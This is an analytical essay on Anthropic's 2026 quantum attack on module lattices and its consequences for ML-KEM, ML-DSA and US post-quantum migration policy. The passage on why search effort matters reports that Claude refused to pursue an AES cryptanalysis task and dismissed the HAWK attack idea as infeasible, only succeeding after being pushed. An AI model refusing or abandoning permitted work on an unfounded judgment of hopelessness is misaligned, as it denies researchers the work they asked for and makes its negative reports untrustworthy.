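Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, compares the affair to a bomb threat followed by an announcement that there was no bomb. He has worked in cybersecurity for a long time but says he is not qualified to assess advanced cryptographic research. He objects that security staff had to drop other work to investigate the claims so that they could answer customers, partners and journalists.

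Walsh gives no figures for the lost time, but some loss is easy to believe because Coinbase had to put out a statement on a Saturday about a threat nobody had confirmed. His claim that the panic was deliberate has much less support. He accuses employees of OpenAI and Anthropic of posting ominous, vague statements but quotes none. The closest known example is Weis's post about CIRG, which Weis clarified the same weekend. Aaronson, who did more than most to spread the factoring rumour, works at the University of Texas at Austin.

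Walsh also argues that investors benefit from such scares. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday of publication, according to Tangermann, who thinks investors believed the company might have a model that could break the web's security. The company had gone public only on 19 November, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson's essay. The rise gives Anthropic a possible motive but isn't evidence that it started the rumours. The shares held most of their value on Tuesday morning, when everyone could read that the result had no practical consequences, so the RSA story may not have been the only reason people bought them.

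Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, made a narrower criticism that is easier to defend. He faulted Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks, which encouraged false reports that it had broken today's encryption. Anthropic could have said that the forthcoming papers did not affect RSA without revealing what they contained. Kobeissi said as much in a single post, and Aaronson had said something similar three days before publication. A broader denial would have needed more care because of the unpublished findings about other cryptography, but Anthropic could have corrected the claim about these papers without one.

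### The case for publishing

None of this shows that Anthropic should have kept the papers secret. CIRG welcomed research of this kind by AI companies, provided they disclose it responsibly. Its members reasoned that NIST can't weigh a weakness it doesn't know about when it chooses the next standards, and neither can an organisation deciding how to protect records for 30 years. Information Age reports that HAWK dropped out of NIST's process after Claude found an attack on it. No one had yet come to depend on the scheme, which shows how early disclosure can help.

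Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture within hours of each other, and Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar. Someone else could likewise have found a lattice attack that Anthropic had hidden, and might not have told the people who rely on the standards.

Privacy International, which is fighting the British government in court over secret orders that weaken encryption, thought that showing the result to a group of outside cryptographers was better than secretly passing methods for breaking encryption to intelligence agencies such as GCHQ and the NSA. Anthropic's choice was less clear-cut than this comparison suggests, because the US government also received the drafts. But Anthropic then published the work, so neither the cryptographers nor the government had a lasting advantage.

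Privacy International made a weaker argument when it reassured readers that most encrypted services use RSA or elliptic curves instead of the new standards. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles connections for many websites. Those connections are safe from the attack because it would take too much computation, a reason Privacy International also mentions.

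Knodel defends the way CIRG and Anthropic coordinated the release and blames the commentary around it. She thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and that journalists and policymakers should turn to independent cryptographers and standards bodies when such rumours appear. She also finds it ironic that cryptographers set up CIRG to give measured advice, yet news of its launch fed the speculation.

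Her advice to wait suits people who don't know the facts, but Murray was criticizing a company that knew them. CIRG could also have avoided some of the trouble by launching months earlier, when a new panel would have attracted little notice, or by delaying its website until the statement was ready.

Each person Anthropic briefed during the two-week delay made a leak more likely. But if the company had published on 16 November without warning, journalists would have had only its own account of the result. The delay allowed CIRG to issue an independent assessment on the day of publication. The papers give every researcher, friendly or hostile, a starting point for a better attack.

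## Whether the attack can be made cheap enough to matter

The published attack is harmless at the sizes in use because it needs more than 2^1000 quantum operations, but a better version might need far fewer. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic says it tried to extend the method to schemes in use and could not. People who otherwise agree about the result can still disagree about which statement deserves more weight, and earlier attacks give some support to both.

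### How much cheaper it would have to become

Cryptographers would have no reason to lower their estimate of ML-KEM-512's strength unless Anthropic's attack became faster than the older attacks, which take about 2^140 operations. That would require a speed-up of more than 2^860 times. A version a trillion trillion times faster, or about 2^80, would leave ML-KEM-512 exactly as secure as before. Even if the attack caught up with the older ones, messages would still be safe, because nobody can run those either.

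Aaronson is right that researchers often improve an algorithm's constants, but ordinary improvements are far too small to make this attack a threat, and CIRG has probably already made some of the easy ones. A threatening version would require a much deeper change to the algorithm.

### What CIRG and Anthropic committed themselves to

CIRG forecast improvements to the attack "in the near future". It did not say how large they would be, so even a modest one would prove it right. If the attack now takes 2^4000 operations, for example, reducing that to 2^2000 would be a major advance, but the attack would still be useless against ML-KEM. CIRG called it "a key question" whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards, but did not answer it. Its forecast is therefore only that research will progress, which is likely. Ryan describes the result as a new line of attack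 that researchers still have to explore, and few people had seen the method before 30 November.

Anthropic's position is harder to establish because most accounts of it are second-hand. Otto reports that the company tested the method and concluded that it "could not become a real-world threat". Tsai quotes a summary by Pieter Arntz of the security firm Malwarebytes, based on a BBC report, in which Anthropic says the method "could not be extended into a practical threat". These phrases could mean that Anthropic failed to extend the attack or that nobody ever will, but tests can support only the first reading. Anthropic also said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which would be odd if it were sure that no one could extend the attack.

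On that reading, the two statements are compatible. Anthropic described what it had already tried, and CIRG predicted what other people would achieve.

Neither CIRG nor Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to judge how likely a practical attack is. CIRG gave a minimum for the computing the attack would need but did not estimate the actual amount. Anthropic has not said how long it spent trying to extend the attack, how many approaches it tried or how much computing it used. When Claude attacked the signature scheme HAWK earlier in the year, Anthropic did report that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

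### Why the effort behind a failed search matters

The July announcement about HAWK also covered an attack on a version of the cipher AES weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Claude at first refused to work on the attack because it thought an improvement was impossible. It wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher kept telling it to look for something new, and three days into a longer run Claude found an idea that made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster.

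Similarly, two Claude agents investigated the idea behind the HAWK attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. If Anthropic had stopped either project a few days earlier, it could have truthfully reported that its model had looked for an attack and found none.

Anthropic's failure to extend the lattice attack could therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how much effort went into the search. Even without those details, there are reasons to take the failure seriously. The model that searched for a practical version was presumably at least as capable as the one that found the original, and a practical attack would have been a far more important discovery. Anthropic also knew by then that Claude tends to give up early on problems it considers hopeless. But without knowing whether the search lasted an afternoon or a month, readers cannot judge how surprising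 its failure is.

### Quantum attacks that did not reach the standards

The closest precedent is the quantum attacks on ideal lattices, the structured lattices with a single block. In 2016 a team that included Regev and Peikert showed how a quantum computer could find fairly short vectors in some of these lattices. A year later a group that included some of the same researchers extended the method to all ideal lattices of the same general kind. So the attack improved quickly, as CIRG expects Anthropic's attack to do.

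The improved version worked on more lattices, but the vectors it found were still too long to break encryption. They could be about 2^√n times as long as the shortest vector, ignoring smaller terms in the exponent. To break ordinary encryption, an attack has to reduce that factor to a fixed power of n, such as n^3. At n = 65,536, 2^√n is 2^256 and n^3 is only 2^48. The attack also still worked only on single blocks, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA use several.

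Both sides can cite this case. The 2016 and 2017 attacks never worked against the problem behind the standards, and no one used them to recover a real ML-KEM key. But nine years later, Anthropic's theorem weakened one of the two obstacles, the restriction to single blocks.

A more dramatic claim came on 10 April 2024, when Chen, in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, provided the errors were small enough compared with the modulus. The algorithm would also have worked on unstructured lattices, finding answers within a factor of about n^4.5 of the best possible. Aaronson, in *That IACR preprint*, thought that even a correct version would not quite break the main lattice schemes, but would leave them "vulnerable to a mere further polynomial improvement" in that factor. By 19 April, Chen had announced an error that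 he did not know how to fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found it independently, according to Matthew Green's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024).

Another scare came in the summer of 2026, when someone claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which Regev had connected to lattices in 2004. The scare lasted about a week before the claim appeared to fail, according to the show notes for Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*. *Beyond LWE* (2026) later examined what such an algorithm would mean if it worked, and found no demonstrated attack on ML-KEM at its actual parameters.

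These two failures are not evidence that Anthropic's attack will always need this much computation. Both claims collapsed because of apparent errors in the mathematics, before anyone could improve a working algorithm. Anthropic's proof has passed a computer check, so it is very unlikely to fail in the same way. Schneier drew a more useful lesson from 2024 in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, where he wrote that Chen's work had not weakened any scheme but had shown how much of the subject was unexplored. He expected more results, and Anthropic published one 30 months later.

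### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was a key agreement scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, not lattices. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation in July 2022, and before the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had found a way to recover its secret keys. Anthropic describes the scheme as "completely broken in an hour on a laptop". The smallest version was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes around 2^143 gates. A laptop performs very roughly 2^43 simple operations in an hour on one core, so the attack reduced the estimated work by a factor of roughly 2^100.

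HAWK lost much less of its strength but did not survive either. It was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates for additional signature standards that NIST advanced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and Anthropic published the resulting attack on 28 July.

| Version of HAWK | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Reduction in the exponent |
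|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test version | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

Anthropic's code recovered working keys for the test version of HAWK, with an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. An attack on HAWK-512 takes 2^108 gates, which would take about ten million years on a machine that performed a billion billion gates a second. But 2^108 is far below the benchmark for NIST's lowest security category. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, explaining that the simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

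### What separates the cases

| Result | Date | Reach at realistic sizes when it was published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum attacks on ideal lattices | 2016–17 | Vectors too long to break encryption, and only one block | Most designers avoided ideal lattices |
| Attack on SIKE | July 2022 | About an hour on a laptop | Scheme broken |
| Chen's algorithm for LWE | April 2024 | Would not quite have broken the main schemes | Error announced within nine days |
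| Claude's attack on HAWK | July 2026 | 2^108 gates for HAWK-512, down from 2^150 | Designers withdrew the scheme the next day |
| Claude's attack on module lattices | November 2026 | Far more than 2^1000 operations for ML-KEM-512, against about 2^140 for older attacks | Standards still in use |

The attacks that broke SIKE and HAWK outperformed every earlier method at realistic sizes as soon as they were published. Researchers could run them, at least against the smaller versions of the schemes, and did not have to guess about future improvements. The quantum attacks on ideal lattices had no such concrete running times, and after nearly ten years they have not led to a break of any NIST standard. So far, Anthropic's new attack is more like these quantum attacks.

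The attack with the better growth rate had less practical effect. Claude's attack on HAWK is still exponential, like the attacks it replaced, but it ended the scheme within a day. Its attack on module lattices is quasi-polynomial when the number of blocks is fixed, which theorists find much more impressive, but it has not changed the estimated strength of any version of ML-KEM.

For Anthropic's new attack to match the older ones against ML-KEM-512, its exponent would have to fall from more than 1,000 to about 140, a cut of at least 86%. The attack on HAWK cut the exponents for the two full-size versions by 28% and 37%. Even the break of SIKE was an improvement of roughly 2^100, far short of the factor of 2^860 needed here. Someone could still find an entirely new method for module lattices, as happened with SIKE, but the danger would then come from a different algorithm, and the speed of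 Anthropic's would be irrelevant.

A result without a concrete estimate of the computation an attack would need can still lead to an attack later, as happened with HAWK. Before Claude found its attack, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half the original dimension. They did not have such a symmetry, and they said that their result did not affect HAWK at the time. According to The Hacker News, Claude then found the missing symmetry.

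The comparison between HAWK and ML-KEM is imperfect. For HAWK, van Gent and Pulles had left one well-defined question open, and answering it would reduce the computation needed by a large, easily estimated amount. CIRG describes no such missing step for ML-KEM in its statement, and does not claim that one exists. Still, the HAWK case shows that AI models are now good at revisiting theoretical results that have gone unused.

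CIRG's forecast of early improvement fits the history of the ideal-lattice attacks, which researchers extended within a year, and even a small improvement would bear it out. The expectation that the attack will never become practical rests on one close precedent, the very large gap between the current attack and a practical one, and Anthropic's search, whose length is unknown. The gap is the strongest evidence of the three because it doesn't depend on how hard Anthropic looked.

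### Classical attacks with slightly better growth

Several attacks published this autumn need no quantum computer, and they are easy to confuse with Anthropic's. Some follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerned the logic puzzle of choosing true or false for many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. Researchers can rewrite other problems, including learning with errors, as long lists of such conditions, so a faster way to solve the puzzle can also mean a faster attack on lattices.

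*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) works out one such attack. Nigel Smart, a cryptographer, lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from himself. The attack is conditional because it assumes a theorem from the preprints on the hypothesis. It is subexponential because the exponent in its running time grows slightly more slowly than the size of the problem. The exponent is proportional to the size of the rewritten problem divided by the square root of that size's logarithm. The divisor is 3.2 for a size of about a thousand and only 4.5 for a size of about a million.

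The formula also omits constants, which are enormous here. Smart concludes that the underlying solver starts to help only at astronomical sizes, so the attack does not beat existing ones at any practical size. He presents the work as a derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack.

Other classical results do not depend on the refutation. In late September, Xuyuan Han, Yiming Gao and Honggang Hu of the University of Science and Technology of China posted *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (2026). The algorithm covered unstructured equations with small errors, and they noted that it did not directly apply to ML-KEM. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) extended the approach to growing versions of all seven lattice candidates from NIST's third round.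 These included the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as well as Falcon and FrodoKEM. OpenAI's models helped the three researchers explore the extensions and draft the paper.

For five of the seven families, including those of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the exponent is about n divided by twice the logarithm of the logarithm of n, where n now counts all the unknowns. That repeated logarithm grows very slowly, from 1.8 for 512 unknowns to 2.6 for a million, using natural logarithms. The attack also needs as much memory as time, up to smaller factors. Gao and colleagues say that their results "do not establish a reduction in the concrete security" of the current parameter sets. The improvement applies to FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, so it does not depend on the repeating pattern in structured ones, and switching to an unstructured scheme would not avoid it.

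Their two papers are a small test of what CIRG expects. Within about a month, and with help from AI, they extended a method to ML-KEM's kind of lattice, but the estimated amount of computation needed to break ML-KEM did not change.

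## Why officials urged a faster move to the standards under attack

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its attack, US security agencies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner than planned. NIST gave the same advice a day later. For most organisations, this meant adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even though the attack had just called the mathematics of both into question. Officials were warning about the older cryptography that the two standards replace, because AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of it.

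### What the agencies asked for

In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, but they still asked industry to upgrade quickly because AI is advancing so fast. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Anthropic and seven other technology companies endorsed the push the same day.

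The NSA also issued guidance for national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance tells operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that commonly protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not describe those methods as broken. For systems that cannot yet be upgraded, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. It continued to support the lattice standards.

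Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was less urgent in its advice. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the warning reinforced the need for organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up their plans. For most users, he recommended "a measured approach", according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

NIST (2026) was the only one of these agencies to comment directly on Anthropic's research. On 3 December it said it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for NIST and the cryptography community to re-evaluate how long quantum-vulnerable encryption, such as RSA and elliptic curves, will remain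 adequate. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is reviewing its standards for such encryption and will soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring them.

So NIST is reconsidering only the old standards. Its confidence in the new ones matters because it spent years evaluating them, but it gave no technical details and, unlike CIRG, no estimate of how much computation the attack would take.

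### Two separate sets of findings

The press had trouble telling the lattice papers apart from the discoveries behind the official warning. Otto wrote that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which could suggest that the agency was responding to the attack. Matishak and Martin more carefully wrote that the connection was unclear, and pointed out that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its position on lattices.

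In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained which discoveries the government meant. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

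| | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Cryptography affected | Structured lattices, the kind ML-KEM and ML-DSA use | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Made public | Full papers and machine-checked proofs | Neither the methods nor the names of the algorithms |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not disclosed |
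| Threat today | None at the sizes in use | Not immediate, according to the companies and the government |

The companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards is harder to check than CIRG's estimate, because outsiders cannot examine the findings. But both companies are acting on it by bringing forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They would have little reason to hurry towards standards they knew had the same weaknesses.

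Several people have suggested which systems are affected, and Soghoian collected the main claims, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed any of them. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves.

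Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced by the same guidance. The NSA had already specified a larger elliptic curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so he would have expected the same choices even without a new attack. His objection weakens Valsorda's inference but does not affect Schneier's report, which depends on a source only Schneier can question.

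### Why CIRG advised against waiting

On 30 November, before the official warnings, CIRG recommended continuing the transition, and its published argument does not depend on the secret findings. An organisation that puts off ML-KEM because of Anthropic's attack has to keep using another system, usually RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break those with far fewer operations than the new attack on ML-KEM needs. Eavesdroppers could also keep traffic they recorded during the delay to decrypt later.

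The agencies urged haste on the grounds that AI is getting better at finding weaknesses. If so, it may find one in ML-KEM next, and organisations would have to migrate twice. Waiting does not remove that risk. RSA and elliptic curves already have a known quantum weakness, and AI can keep searching them for others. Much of the migration work, such as finding where an organisation uses cryptography and replacing equipment that cannot be updated, would also still be useful after a second change.

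The objection to the speed of the move is stronger than the objection to its direction. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, without the years of planning and testing, and expects it to cost more and take down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. NIST asked for "both urgency and care". Ryan's advice to do nothing for now is consistent with all this, because he was addressing organisations that already run ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

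### A web connection that uses both kinds of cryptography

Systems can add ML-KEM while keeping the older scheme. Many connections use a hybrid, which combines the two so that an attacker must break both. The White House memorandum to federal agencies *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) describes how this works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. For example, a browser could connect to a bank using both ML-KEM-768 and an elliptic-curve scheme called X25519.

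The browser opens by sending two public keys, 32 bytes for X25519 and 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM. The bank's server replies with its own 32-byte X25519 key and a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext. Each side can now compute two 32-byte shared secrets, one from each scheme. They join the two secrets and feed the result into a function that turns it into the session keys. An eavesdropper who learned only the elliptic-curve secret would still face 2^256 possibilities for the ML-KEM secret, and could not work out the session keys.

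| What the eavesdropper has | X25519 alone | ML-KEM-768 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers and the published attacks | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A practical new attack on the elliptic curve | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| A practical new attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| A large quantum computer and the published attacks | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
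| A large quantum computer and a far better attack on ML-KEM | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Today the eavesdropper would have to break both schemes with ordinary computers. If the unpublished weaknesses turn out to affect elliptic curves, ML-KEM would protect the connection even before anyone builds a large quantum computer. Once such a computer exists, only ML-KEM would protect it. Anthropic's attack would matter in that case if someone improved it enough, but the connection would then be no less secure than one that had never adopted ML-KEM.

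The table covers only eavesdropping. The browser also has to verify that it is talking to the bank, and the bank's server usually proves this with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. Someone who could forge that signature while the connection was being set up could pose as the bank and agree on both secrets directly with the browser. Only new signatures, such as ML-DSA, would prevent this, and web servers have adopted them more slowly than ML-KEM.

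The best-known deployment figure, Martin's report that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, covers key agreement, not signatures. It is also little evidence of progress in office networks, industrial equipment or government databases. A few companies that control browsers and large networks can switch on ML-KEM for millions of people through ordinary updates, but someone has to find and replace the cryptography in an old building-access system one device at a time.

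### CIRG's other advice

CIRG recommended that anyone adopting the current standards choose the highest security level that each application can support. For the bank, moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 would add 384 bytes to the public key and 480 to the ciphertext. It would also raise the number of blocks from three to four, which should make both the older attacks and Anthropic's harder. The extra margin would help against gradual improvements in attacks, but might not help against a completely new method.

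CIRG also encouraged hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. Vought agreed that a hybrid can reduce risk during the transition, but called it "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and told agencies to weigh the added complexity. He was discussing hybrids that pair an old scheme with a new one, like the bank's. To survive a quantum attack on lattices, a hybrid would need a second post-quantum scheme, such as the code-based HQC, whose standard is still unfinished. CIRG's advice also covers such pairs, which would protect against the danger in the last row of the table.

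Its third recommendation was to design systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly if it fails. Under Vought's memorandum, for example, developers should keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file so that an administrator can change it without waiting for new software. But an attacker who interferes with the opening messages may be able to push both sides into using the weakest scheme they still accept, so administrators also need to be able to switch old schemes off.

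These measures help little if organisations have no other standards to switch to. CIRG "strongly" recommended that NIST and other bodies give priority to new public-key standards based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. Of CIRG's advice, this responds most directly to Anthropic's result, but organisations cannot carry it out themselves.

CIRG's request that AI companies share what they tried and which systems withstood attack may be the hardest to fulfil. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had argued the day before that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.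 Restrictions might keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they could also prevent outsiders from learning how well ML-KEM withstood later searches.

### The deadlines in US policy

The government had set its main deadlines months before Anthropic's papers appeared. Press accounts differ on those deadlines, partly because the accounts combine several documents. Matishak and Martin wrote that President Trump's June executive order gave agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, while Otto wrote that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030.

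Neither account matches the order itself, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which does not mention 2035. Its 2030 and 2031 deadlines for agencies apply only to high-value assets and high-impact systems, where a failure would do the most damage. They do not cover national security systems. The 2035 date for everything else comes from Vought's memorandum, issued two days later.

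*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate timetable for NIST's own standards. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), which means that organisations may still use them but should recognise the risk. It will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

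| Date | Requirement | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms | NSA |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems must use post-quantum key agreement | Executive order |
| 31 December 2030 | Covered federal contractors must comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | Rule that the executive order told regulators to propose |
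| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated | NIST, under review |
| 31 December 2031 | High-value and high-impact federal systems must use post-quantum signatures | Executive order |
| 2035 | Remaining federal civilian systems should finish migrating | Vought's memorandum |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves no longer allowed | NIST, under review |

Key agreement moves to the new standards before signatures because eavesdroppers can already record traffic to decrypt later. NIST published its timetable on 27 October and announced 37 days later that it would bring the dates forward, but it has not yet given new ones.
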